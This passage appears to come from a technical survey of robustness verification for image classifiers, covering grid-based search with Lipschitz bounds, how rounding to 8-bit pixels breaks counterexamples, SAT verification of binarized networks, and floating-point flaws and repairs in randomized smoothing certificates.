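The main published example is an MNIST image of a 4, classified by a convolutional network with a test accuracy of 99.36%. DeepGame found a misclassified image at a Euclidean distance of 2.84, which is an upper bound on the true radius, and reported a lower bound of 0.012. The upper bound is about 237 times the lower one, so the true radius remains very uncertain. Each round of Monte Carlo search took minutes, while the time for each A* round increased from minutes to hours as the tree expanded.

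Wu and colleagues' theorem does not support their description of 0.012 as a radius of absolute safety if the figure is a lower bound on FMSR. To get a bound for real-valued images, they would have to subtract h from it, and h is 14τ for 784 pixels. A search over grid images alone would therefore have to rule out every misclassification within 14τ before it proved anything about the images in between. That region contains more than 10¹⁸⁰ grid images, and even a complete search to a depth of two steps covers about 1.2 million of them. The margin at the original image could justify a radius of 0.012 on its own if 0.012·K is no larger than that margin, but the paper does not give the Lipschitz constants needed to check this.

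The competitive version produced a narrower range for a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, whose pixels DeepGame had divided into ten features. In its results after three rounds, at least one feature was still robust at a distance of 0.48, and beyond 1.75 an attacker could succeed using any one of them.

DeepGame was more convincing as a tool for finding mistakes. On MNIST, it changed an average of 6.11 pixels to cause a misclassification and took 4.06 seconds, compared with 7.07 pixels and 17.06 seconds for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, another program, L0-TRE, changed slightly fewer pixels on average than DeepGame (2.62 compared with 2.86).

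Wu and colleagues also tested the winning network from a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. Each image has 37,632 input values, but changing an average of 4.85 of them was enough to change the class. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green. Running the network on an altered image confirms that the class changed, so these results don't depend on a Lipschitz constant.

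In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) extended the method to a network that classifies short videos of human actions. They placed the grid on the optical flow, which records how each pixel appears to move from one frame to the next. For a video of a hammer throw, they reported a Euclidean lower bound of 52.95 after 1,000 rounds and an upper bound of 5,670.31 after 20 rounds. For floor gymnastics, the lower bound was 146.61 and the upper bound was 2,100.45.

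Wu and Kwiatkowska state that their lower bounds cover all inputs, not only grid points. As with MNIST, their theorem requires first subtracting half the grid width from these bounds, and this half-width is at least 112τ for a flow field of 224 × 224 values.

For videos, the Lipschitz condition limits how far apart two videos may be, but τ measures a change in the optical flow. The relation between the two depends on the program that extracts the flow, and Wu and Kwiatkowska leave it open. A small change in flow could correspond to a large change in pixels. They observed that making a frame brighter hardly affects its flow, so a safe radius for the flow gives little assurance about changes in brightness. They therefore calculated a separate bound for brightness.

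### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

Wu and colleagues assume that a Lipschitz constant is available. They point out that the usual network layers have one, and that FastLin/FastLip, CROWN or DeepGO could estimate it. In practice, they choose a fixed τ instead of calculating it from a Lipschitz constant, so their theorem applies only if the chosen τ satisfies the margin condition.

Any Lipschitz check can give a false result if its estimate of the Lipschitz constant is too small. Suppose the margin at x is 0.5 and the verifier uses K = 2, although the true value is 10. It reports that f is safe within 0.25 of x, but the true constant guarantees safety only within 0.05, so a misclassified image could lie 0.1 away. The same mistake permits a grid that is five times too coarse, so whole regions of the wrong class can lie between grid points.

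A small K also inflates the estimates that A* uses. Wu and colleagues warn that estimates above the true distance cannot give a lower bound. Such estimates are useful only for finding misclassified images faster, and DeepGame deliberately inflates them for that purpose.

Wu and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method needs only a Lipschitz constant and not the network's weights. The search itself does not use the weights, but obtaining a reliable constant still requires analysing them or designing the network so that the constant holds.

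### What verifiers use instead of grids

In their review of related work, Wu and colleagues already mentioned bound propagation, in programs such as CROWN and DeepPoly, and mixed-integer solvers, both of which later became standard. They objected that methods such as CROWN produce a bound but cannot improve it with more computing time. Branch and bound removes this limitation.

α,β-CROWN combines the two. Its bounds hold for all real-valued images in the region, so it does not need to cover the region with points. If the bounds are inconclusive, halving the range of each of 784 pixels would create 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. For images, it is usually better to split on the ReLUs instead. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative in the region needs no split, so for small regions and suitably trained networks few cases may remain.

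Abstract interpretation, the approach behind DeepPoly, also remains in use. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) uses it to assess how serious a violation is, since a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict does not distinguish a marginally unsafe action from a dangerous one.

Lipschitz constants are still used to certify individual images from a single run. This works best when the network is trained to have a small K, because the certified radius m(x)/K is then large enough to be useful.

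## Images with finitely many pixel values: exact solvers and vanishing counterexamples

An 8-bit image already has a grid of 256 levels per colour channel, so nobody has to choose a grid for a search or add a rounding layer. Most verifiers still search a region of real-valued images. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) defines the competition's task this way, with both P and the counterexample referring to lists of real numbers.

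A proof loses nothing by this. If f gives an acceptable output at every real point of a region, it also does so at every 8-bit image in the region, because those images are some of its points. A counterexample has no such guarantee. Suppose a network with a single pixel as input computes

f(x) = max(0, 1 − 1000·|x − 0.5|)

and the specification requires f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x from 0.49 to 0.51. A complete verifier correctly refutes it, for example with x = 0.5, where the output is 1. But the output exceeds 0.5 only within 0.0005 of that point. The nearest levels in a file, 127/255 and 128/255, are both about 0.002 away, and the output there is 0. The specification is false for real inputs and true for every image file.

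If the rounded counterexample satisfies the specification, another 8-bit image in the region might still violate it. A verifier that is sound and complete over the reals is therefore sound but incomplete for 8-bit images.

### How often counterexamples disappear

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), Bu, Duan and colleagues call this the discretisation problem and describe an image classifier as a normaliser followed by a network. The normaliser converts each integer pixel value k in the file to the value the network expects, which may be k/255, k/255 − 0.5 or 2k/255 − 1, depending on the software. Saving a real-valued image to a file and loading it again applies a uniform quantiser q, with a step of 1/255 in the first two cases and 2/255 in the third. A counterexample v survives if f still misclassifies q(v).

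Bu and colleagues first examined 35 published methods for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Ten of the 35 were verification methods. Only one method, BIM, searched directly among whole-number images. Another five worked with real numbers but took rounding into account, and the remaining 29 did not. Five verification methods that claim completeness, including Planet, MIPVerify and ReluVal, are no longer complete when applied to image files.

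They then ran 20 open-source tools with default settings, rounded every adversarial example, and classified it again. Most of the ImageNet tests used 100 photographs, one from each of 100 classes. The number of MNIST images varied with the speed of the tool. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Tool | Type | Data | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | verifier | MNIST | 42% | 0% |
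| Planet | verifier | MNIST | 100% | 46% |
| Carlini–Wagner | attack | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| Bandits | attack | ImageNet | 94% | 11% |
| DeepFool | attack | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| NES-PGD | attack | ImageNet | 100% | 53% |
| FGSM | attack | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| BIM | attack | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |

Rounding reduced the success rate of 14 of the 20 tools, and eight of them lost more than half of their adversarial examples. The rates do not rank the tools, as Bu and colleagues point out, because the networks, data and settings differed. The figures for the verifiers also come from small tests. MIPVerify ran its introductory demonstration on 100 images, and Planet produced only 20 images. (A rate of 46% is impossible for exactly 20 images, so one of Planet's two figures must be inexact.)

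The losses depend mainly on how far past the class boundary a method goes. A method that minimises the change to an image stops just beyond the boundary, where a small rounding error can undo the misclassification. Rounding moves each value by at most 1/510, but the total Euclidean distance can reach 0.055 for an MNIST image and about 1.0 for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels. The misclassification is certain to survive rounding if the wrong class leads by more than K·s/2, where K and s are the same as in the earlier condition for whole cells.

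Rounding undid none of BIM's successful attacks in its original implementation. Foolbox, a collection of attack programs, adds a search that moves each adversarial example back towards the original image until it lies close to the decision boundary. With that search switched on, rounding undid 90% of BIM's successes.

Carlini and Wagner had already described the problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They expected rounding to "slightly degrade" their adversarial examples and proposed repairing them by searching whole-number images, changing one pixel at a time. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked after rounding. When Bu and colleagues tested the repair on MNIST, it recovered many of the lost examples without making the perturbations larger. The 10% in the table is therefore the rate for the attack without this repair.

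Later measurements gave similar results. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) compared attacks with and without the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers, and found almost no difference when the changes to the image were large. When they were small, rounding sometimes returned an image to its true class. In *DMS* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen attacks on ten networks and also found that storing the images as whole numbers weakened the attacks considerably. Their program uses the network's gradient to decide whether to round each pixel up or down, and it preserved more attacks than rounding to the nearest number, always rounding down or always rounding up. A counterexample that disappears under ordinary rounding may therefore still have a misclassified whole-number image very close to it, so its disappearance is weak evidence of robustness.

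The file format also affects whether a counterexample survives being saved. According to Zhu and colleagues, PNG and BMP store whole numbers without loss, while JPEG also stores whole numbers but applies compression that can change an image already on the grid. TIFF and OpenEXR can store floating-point values, so they may preserve a real-valued counterexample almost unchanged.

### Using the grid without a new solver

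A verifier can gain a little from the grid by choosing the region carefully. A common radius for MNIST is ε = 0.3, or 76.5 levels. Pixel values in 8-bit images differ by whole levels, so a radius of 76/255 covers exactly the same images, and the smaller region is easier to prove safe. Its limits are also grid points, so rounding a counterexample cannot move it outside the region. When Bu and colleagues changed FGSM's step from 0.3 to 76/255, rounding no longer affected its adversarial examples.

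This adjustment does not remove the real-valued points between the images. A mixed-integer solver could exclude them by requiring 255·x to be a whole number for every pixel value x, but that would add 784 whole-number variables for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Sampling the inputs of an unchanged network has the opposite weakness, because it can miss rare violations. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) give this warning in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* about one mode of their program FANNet+, which tests a network at regular intervals. For two ACAS Xu properties, they used steps of 10,000 for distance, 1 for the angles and 500 for the speeds. A second mode keeps some inputs symbolic and fixes the others at sampled values. It never reports a property as proved, but its counterexamples are inputs on which f really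 fails. In one case it found a violation where two other verifiers, Reluplex and Marabou, had reported that none existed, and Naseer and colleagues confirmed the violation by running the network.

### Turning a pixel into true-or-false variables

Jia and Rinard (2020) made input quantisation part of the network in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, a year before their work on aircraft. In a binarized network, every weight is −1 or 1, or 0 where training has removed a connection, and every activation between layers is 0 or 1. Such networks suit SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

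Each neuron inside the network adds and subtracts zeros and ones and compares the result with a threshold. Since −x equals (1 − x) − 1, the solver can replace a subtracted activation x with its logical negation, 1 − x, and adjust the threshold. The neuron's output then depends only on whether enough statements in a list are true.

The first layer does not fit this scheme because its inputs are pixel brightnesses, and a true-or-false variable cannot hold a real number. The solver could represent a floating-point or whole number bit by bit, but the formula would then have to encode all the carrying and rounding needed to add hundreds of them.

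Jia and Rinard therefore round every pixel to q(x) = s·v, where v is the whole number nearest to x/s. The step s is the same for all pixels, so it can move into the neuron's threshold. With s = 0.1, for example, the condition

q(x₁) − q(x₂) ≥ 0.14

becomes v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1.4. The left side is a whole number, so this means v₁ − v₂ ≥ 2. The real numbers have disappeared from the condition without any approximation beyond the rounding in q.

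The solver still needs variables for the values that an attacker can give each pixel. If v can range from a to c, Jia and Rinard introduce c − a true-or-false variables and write

v = a + t₁ + t₂ + … + t₍c₋a₎

where each true variable counts as 1. Several combinations could represent the same value, so they add the rule that a variable may be true only if all earlier ones are. The variables then fill up in order like the column of a thermometer, and each value has exactly one representation.

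Suppose v₁ can be 3, 4 or 5 and v₂ can be 2 or 3. Then v₁ = 3 + t₁ + t₂ and v₂ = 2 + u, and the condition v₁ − v₂ ≥ 2 becomes t₁ + t₂ − u ≥ 1. Replacing −u by (1 − u) − 1 gives t₁ + t₂ + (1 − u) ≥ 2, so at least two of the statements "t₁", "t₂" and "not u" must be true. The first layer now has the same kind of constraint as all the others.

### How many values a pixel can reach

The number of variables depends on how many grid points a pixel can reach. For the uniform quantiser with offset b that Jia and Rinard later used for aircraft, a pixel x that an attacker can change by up to ε in either direction can reach

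N(x) = round((x + ε − b)/s) − round((x − ε − b)/s) + 1

values. Near black or white, the limits x − ε and x + ε must first be clamped to the range of the image.

Take s = 32, ε = 8 and b = 0 on the scale from 0 to 255. For a pixel value of 100, the limits are 92 and 108. Dividing by 32 gives 2.875 and 3.375, which both round to 3, so N = 1 and the network always receives 96. For a pixel value of 110, the limits are 102 and 118. Dividing by 32 gives 3.1875 and 3.6875, which round to 3 and 4, so N = 2 and the network receives either 96 or 128.

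The attacker has no influence over a pixel with value 100. If every pixel in an image is like this, running the network once proves that f(q(x)) is robust at that image, however sensitive f is. Rounding helps the attacker when the pixel value is 110, because raising it to 113 crosses the cell boundary at 112 and turns a change of 3 levels in the file into a change of 32 at the network's input.

If s is greater than 2ε, no pixel can reach more than two values, and if brightnesses are evenly distributed, a fraction 2ε/s of pixels can reach two. In the example, this fraction is one half. An image with k such pixels has 2ᵏ possible rounded versions. For k = 12, a computer can run the network on all 4,096 versions, but for k = 500 there are too many to run, so checking them requires a solver or a verifier that uses the network's structure.

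A larger step leaves fewer pixels near a boundary but makes each jump larger and removes more detail from the image. One response, used in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020), is to add random noise before rounding during training, so that a pixel near a boundary can round either way. This can make the network less sensitive to the jump, but a verifier still has to check the same set of values.

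### The steps that Jia and Rinard chose

A step of 1/255 would reproduce 8-bit images exactly. Jia and Rinard chose much larger steps, 0.61 for MNIST and 0.064 for CIFAR-10, each slightly more than twice the largest ε in their tests (0.3 and 8/255). They reason that a robust network's prediction should not change when the input changes by up to ε, so rounding at a scale of 2ε should remove little information the network could use. They report that several step sizes made no noticeable difference to test accuracy.

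With a step of 0.61, an MNIST pixel reaches the network as 0, 0.61 or 1.22. Applying the formula for N(x) to all 256 brightness levels shows how uneven the effect is:

| ε | Levels that reach one value | Levels that reach two values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 157 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 252 |

Black is one of the levels that can reach only one value in both rows, so an attacker cannot change the black background that makes up most of an MNIST image. White pixels can reach two values in both rows, and lowering one by 0.1 in the file lowers the network's input from 1.22 to 0.61, a drop about six times as large.

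The coarse steps also almost eliminate the discretisation problem. Each cell is many levels wide, so for nearly every combination of grid points the solver can choose, some 8-bit image within ε rounds to it. For MNIST, the only exceptions involve pixels at levels 103 and 208 when ε = 0.1, and at levels 154 and 157 when ε = 0.3. For these pixels, the largest whole-number changes allowed, 25 and 76 levels respectively, stop just short of the cell boundary. Only a fractional level, which an 8-bit image cannot store, can cross it. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255 or 8/255, there are no exceptions. Any counterexample from the solver therefore corresponds to a real 8-bit image unless it relies on a pixel at one of those MNIST levels.

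A proof from this method applies to f(q(x)), the same network that Jia and Rinard train, so they do not have to alter a finished system to make the proof relevant.

### Accuracy and solving times

Jia and Rinard compared their binarized networks with published results by Xiao and colleagues for real-valued networks of the same architecture. The table gives results for the larger of the two architectures. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The times are averages per image.

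| Data and ε | Binarized: accuracy | Binarized: proved | Binarized: time | Real-valued: accuracy | Real-valued: proved | Real-valued: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% | 91.68% | 0.11 s | 98.95% | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0.12 s | 97.54% | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% | 30.49% | 0.18 s | 61.41% | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0.18 s | 42.81% | 19.8% | 422 s |

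Across both architectures, verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarized networks than for the real-valued ones. The solver settled every image within its 120-second limit, and building the formula took far longer than solving it. The real-valued times come from the earlier paper, not from a rerun on the same computer, but hardware alone could hardly explain ratios this large.

Binarized networks are less accurate, especially on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where accuracy was 14 percentage points lower. Their apparent advantage on MNIST with ε = 0.3 is largely because the real-valued verifier timed out on 24.1% of the images. With the smaller architecture, that verifier proved 80.68%, more than was proved for either binarized network.

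Input rounding makes the encoding compact, but it does not explain most of the speed. Jia and Rinard also modified the solver to handle counting constraints directly and trained the networks to have few connections and low thresholds. On 40 MNIST images, a different way of removing connections cut the smaller network's average solving time from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds. Jia and Rinard did not measure how solving time changes with the step s, so how much rounding contributes is unknown.

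The effect of ε on solving time is consistent with the count of reachable values. For the small MNIST network trained with ε = 0.1, the average solving time rose from 0.0004 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 0.0713 seconds at ε = 0.3, while the number of brightness levels that can reach two values rose from 99 to 252.

Binarized networks can also be verified without rounding the inputs. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) cites both Jia and Rinard's method and a 2023 method for continuous inputs.

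### Bit-depth reduction as a defence

Before researchers used coarse rounding to make proofs easier, some had proposed it as a defence, hoping it would erase an attacker's small changes. Xu and colleagues called this colour-depth reduction, and it worked well on MNIST with only two levels, since most pixels there are nearly black or nearly white and so far from the boundary at 0.5. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, could prove robustness for MNIST but found no substantial improvement on CIFAR-10, traffic signs or ImageNet. The pixels of such images do not form well-separated groups, so keeping enough detail requires many closely spaced levels, and small changes easily push pixels from one level to the next. Rounding also made the defence look stronger than it was, because its gradient is zero almost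 everywhere, which leaves a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by running the network with rounding but calculating gradients as if the rounding were absent or smooth. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, used this approach against successive versions of the SABRE defence. His attack succeeded on 21% of MNIST images rounded to 0 or 1, and on 100% when he allowed one decimal place. On CIFAR-10, a version that rounded to eight levels seemed to keep 90% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% once he left the rounding out of the gradient calculation.

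## Randomized smoothing: rounding noisy inputs to make certificates sound

Rounding pixels did little to make colour-image classifiers robust. Randomized smoothing instead gets its robustness from random noise, and uses rounding to ensure that the noisy inputs on a computer follow the probability distribution that the proof assumes.

### A certificate from noisy votes

A smoothed classifier adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input x and runs an ordinary classifier F on the result. It repeats this many times and outputs the class that F returns most often. With two classes, 0 and 1, the score of class 1 is

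f̂(x) = probability that F(x + ε) = 1

where ε is the noise, and the smoothed classifier chooses class 1 if f̂(x) is above 0.5. If the winning class has a probability of at least p at x, the decision stays the same at every input within the Euclidean distance

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.64.

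The formula is easiest to see for one input x and a classifier F that returns 1 for values above a threshold t. Then f̂(x) = Φ((x − t)/σ), which falls to 0.5 at x = t, and the distance from x to t is σΦ⁻¹(f̂(x)). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that for any other F with the same score at x, the score cannot fall to 0.5 any closer to x. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) states the result as Φ⁻¹(f̂(x)) having Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any F. The method therefore needs no bound on the network's layers. In 2022, Voráček and Hein described it as the only certification method that had scaled to ImageNet.

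For most networks, computing f̂(x) exactly is impractical, so a program has to estimate it. Voráček and Hein draw 100,000 noisy inputs, count the votes and take a lower confidence bound as p. The bound exceeds the true probability in at most 0.1% of cases, so the certificate can fail at most that often. Sampling also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote gives a p of only about 0.99993 and therefore a radius of 3.81σ.

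### A test that every real number passes

The counterexample that Voráček and Hein constructed has a single input and the classifier

F(x) = 1 if (x − 210/255) + 210/255 equals x, and 0 otherwise.

In real arithmetic, F always returns 1. In floating point, the subtraction and addition each round their result, so the final value can differ from x in its last digits.

With σ = 0.5, all the noisy versions of 210/255 passed the test. A simple confidence bound gave p = 0.994 and a certified radius of 1.26, and the tighter standard bound gives a radius of 1.9. Both radii cover the input 0, which is about 0.82 away, but only 46% of the noisy versions of 0 passed, so the smoothed classifier chooses the other class there.

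For example, in a toy 8-bit format, values are 0.125 apart between 2 and 4, and 0.25 apart between 4 and 8. Adding noise of −4.5 to the input 6.5 gives 2, and adding the next available value, −4.25, gives 2.25. No noise value gives 2.125, although the format can represent it, so a noisy input of 2.125 cannot have come from 6.5. It can have come from 0, because adding noise to 0 leaves the noise unchanged.

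The corresponding test for 6.5 detects this. Subtracting 6.5 from 2.125 gives −4.375, which the format rounds to −4.5, and adding 6.5 back gives 2 instead of 2.125. For 2.25, both operations are exact, so 2.25 passes the test.

The last digits of a noisy input can thus reveal the original input, which undermines the theorem. Votes at x constrain the votes at a nearby x′ only because the noise around both produces largely the same values. Voráček and Hein checked this overlap for single pixels with σ = 1. For brightness levels of 5/255 or more, they found another level at most 2/255 away that could have produced fewer than 99% of the same noisy values.

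The overlap almost disappears over a whole image. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are this bright, there is a similar image that could have produced at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶ of the original's noisy versions, or about two in ten million. A sample of 100,000 noisy versions would probably contain none of these.

### False certificates for CIFAR-10

For a whole image a, the classifier can apply the test to every pixel value and return 1 only if all pass. With σ = 1, the certified radius around a is 3.81. Voráček and Hein brightened 512 randomly chosen values by one level in each CIFAR-10 test image, which moved the image a Euclidean distance of less than 0.09. The share of votes for class 1 fell to 20% or less for every image.

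They then constructed a classifier with apparently perfect results. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and took 1,000 test images. The classifier uses the rounding test to recognise noisy versions of these images and returns the correct class. For any other input, it only checks whether the first value is above 127/255. Standard smoothing certifies all 1,000 images with a radius of 3, yet each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The same perturbation, which shifts the first value by 240/255 and lowers every other value by 1/255, works for all images of a class.

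For most images, this shift moves the first value outside the range from 0 to 1, so the result is not a valid image. It still refutes the certificate, because the certificate covers every real-valued input within the radius. Brightening 512 values by one level gives a valid image if none of them is already at the maximum.

A dishonest developer could use such a classifier near the images of a leaked test set and an ordinary network everywhere else. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel cars that detected emissions tests. They found no substantial difference between sound and unsound certificates for the ordinary networks they tested. There is no evidence yet of failures that were not deliberately constructed.

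### Sampling the rounded input directly

One repair is to round the noisy input to a much coarser grid before F receives it, which removes the revealing digits. Numerical errors can then change the rounded result only for values very close to a cell boundary. For 32-bit arithmetic and a grid spacing of about 10⁻², Voráček and Hein estimate that 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 86% of noisy ImageNet images contain no such value. A program could count the remaining noisy images as votes against the certified class. In 16-bit arithmetic, where errors are around 10⁻⁴, too many images would contain values near a boundary.

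This repair is incomplete even in 32-bit arithmetic, because standard samplers also use floating-point operations to generate the noise. The Box–Muller transform, for example, turns uniform random numbers into normal ones, and floating-point errors change the resulting distribution in ways that are hard to bound. Rounding the sampler's output does not correct its probabilities. Voráček and Hein do not have an attack that exploits a normal sampler, but they note that Mironov used a similar weakness in a Laplace sampler to break a privacy guarantee in 2012.

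They therefore do without a normal sampler. With brightness measured in levels from 0 to 255, a map g_k rounds each noisy value to the nearest whole number and clamps it to the range from −k to k + 255. Each pixel then has only 2k + 256 possible values. The probability of a value a between the two ends is the area under the normal curve over its cell:

P(a) = Φ((a + 1/2 − x)/σ) − Φ((a − 1/2 − x)/σ)

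The lowest and highest values also receive the tails of the curve. Voráček and Hein call this the discretised normal distribution.

On this scale, σ = 0.5 becomes 127.5 levels. F then receives a pixel with x = 210 as 210 with probability about 0.0031 and as 0 with probability about 0.0008. For x = 0, the two probabilities are swapped. Both pixels can produce the same grid values, so a single grid value no longer rules out either pixel.

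To draw from this distribution, the program calculates the cumulative probabilities to as many digits as it needs and multiplies them by 2⁶⁴. It then draws a random whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and returns the grid value whose interval contains it. With 8 in place of 2⁶⁴, for example, three grid values with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 have boundaries at 2.4 and 6.4. Draws of 0 and 1 give the first value, 3 to 5 the second, and 7 the third. A draw of 2 stands for the interval from 2 to 3, which contains the boundary at 2.4, so the program cannot assign it to either value. It cannot assign a draw of 6 either, because the interval from 6 to 7 contains the boundary at 6.4.

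The program counts such a draw as a vote against the certified class. With 64 bits, the chance that this affects even one pixel value in 100,000 noisy ImageNet images is below 0.0004%.

The method assumes only a supply of fair coin tosses. Ordinary programs use pseudo-random numbers, and Voráček and Hein suggest a cryptographically secure generator as a reasonable substitute.

Lin and colleagues had earlier proposed smoothing in whole-number arithmetic with a discrete Gaussian, which gives each whole number a probability proportional to the height of the normal curve at that point. The discretised normal instead uses the area under the curve across each number's cell. These areas are the exact probabilities of rounded normal noise, which connects the discretised normal to the theorem. Voráček and Hein also found an incorrect step in the earlier proof.

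### Which classifier the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed version of F(g_k(·)), not to F itself or to the smoothed version of F without rounding. A deployed system must therefore use the same rounding map and σ, and decide by a vote over noisy inputs.

The noise is added before the rounding, so a small change in x changes the probabilities of the grid points only slightly, and the score does not jump at cell boundaries as it does for f(q(x)). The theorem holds for any classifier, so g_k can be counted as part of the classifier, and the rounding does not reduce the certified radius when x is a stored image.

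Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, confirm that applying a fixed operation after the Gaussian draw preserves the certificate, but discarding some of the noisy inputs can invalidate it. In their example, with σ = 1, a classifier keeps only noisy inputs below −1 or above 1 and classifies them by sign. At x = −0.1, 57.6% of the inputs it keeps are negative, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, even though the decision changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Counting the ambiguous inputs (here, those between −1 and 1) as votes against the class, instead of discarding them, avoids this error. Their certification procedure starts from exact Gaussian samples, so a floating-point implementation would also need a sound sampler.

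Rounding errors inside the network need no separate treatment, because F receives exact grid values and the theorem makes no assumption about how F calculates its answer. F can therefore be the network as the program computes it, as long as the result does not depend on earlier calls. The real-arithmetic certificates that Murray examined lack this advantage. The remaining source of error is the computation of the confidence bound and σΦ⁻¹(p), because the published algorithm does not specify how to round these results safely.

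Audio certificates also need to specify the certified object. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise to a waveform and adding it to features computed from the waveform both give valid certificates, but that these certificates are not comparable. The paper recommends reporting any transformation applied after the noise, and g_k is one.

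### Accuracy and running time

With the repair, the classifier that tests for 210/255 has a certified radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the input 0. The perturbations that fooled the constructed CIFAR-10 classifier also lie outside its new certified radii.

For ordinary networks, the certificates hardly change. The table shows the share of 500 CIFAR-10 test images that a 110-layer network classified correctly with at least the given certified radius.

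| σ | Smoothing | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | standard | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.2% | 46.8% | 0% |
| 0.25 | with g_k | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 46.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | standard | 70.6% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 40.8% | 33.8% |
| 0.5 | with g_k | 70.8% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 41.0% | 33.8% |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points corresponds to one image. The zeros for σ = 0.25 are due to the limited number of samples, since even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.95. On two other sets of CIFAR-10 networks, tested with 10,000 samples per image, the two methods differed by at most five images out of 500, and the sound method sometimes did better.

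With the same noise reused for every image, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with the sound method and 9.82 seconds with the standard one. Reuse is possible because the input x is a whole number of levels, so the program can draw rounded noise around 0 once and then add x exactly, in integer arithmetic. Drawing new noise for each image raised the time to 31.70 seconds, and for ImageNet from 8.67 to 129 seconds. Reusing the noise leaves each certificate's failure probability at 0.001, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise could invalidate many certificates at once.

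### Inputs that do not lie on a grid

Voráček and Hein suggest two extensions for real-valued inputs, where the program cannot simply add x to stored whole-number noise. The first calculates the probabilities of the grid values separately for every input value. It loses no certified radius but is slow for large inputs. Rounding to a very coarse grid after adding the noise reduces the work, and with two grid values per pixel the program needs only one probability per pixel.

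The second is the method described earlier, which certifies the nearest grid point x′ and subtracts its distance from x. This distance is at most about 0.028 for a CIFAR-10 image and a step of 1/1000. The radius at x′ may also be smaller than the radius at x by up to the same amount, because σΦ⁻¹(f̂(x)) changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore at most about 0.055 smaller than if x were certified directly. If the deployed classifier rounds its inputs before adding the noise, the loss is larger, as with any input-quantised network.

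Even for stored images, the grid should be the same before and after adding noise. If the image levels were multiples of 1/255 but the noisy values were rounded to multiples of 1/256, the program would have to calculate about 256 times as many probabilities.

### Attacks on the last digits of a radius

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited errors in the calculation of the radius itself. Their search moves from x towards the decision boundary by exactly the computed radius, then tries many inputs that differ from this point only in their last digits.

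For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the exact radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so no attack within it should succeed. Jin and colleagues nevertheless found successful attacks within the computed radius for about half of the random linear classifiers with many inputs. The success rate was about 5% when they replaced the floating-point distance of each attack with a guaranteed upper bound. One handwritten digit had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, but a perturbation with a computed length of 333.6087764918924 changed its classification. They also found violations for neural networks that a mixed-integer solver had verified.

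Their results for randomized smoothing are less convincing. On a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they report an attack success rate of 21.11% with σ = 7 and 100 samples per vote. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack and give two possible reasons. A simple majority at the attacked input may be an accident of sampling, so a proper counterexample also needs a confidence bound at that input. The search also tries up to 1,000 inputs per image, which makes such an accident much more likely.

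The success rate fell to 4.79% when the sample size was raised to 10,000, which supports this criticism because more samples do not reduce rounding errors in the formula for the radius. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability that smoothing already allows.

Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound, rounds the bounds outwards, and reports the lower bound of the resulting radius. This reduced the attacks' success rate on random linear classifiers to 0%. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses exact fractions instead. This avoids an error that led an earlier certifier to compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with tiny weights.

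The false certificate around 210/255 arose because the noisy inputs do not have the distribution that the theorem requires. The radius formula gives the correct radius for the measured p, so using interval arithmetic in it would not have prevented the false certificate. A careful implementation would use both interval arithmetic and exact sampling, because they solve different problems.

### Smoothing without random sampling

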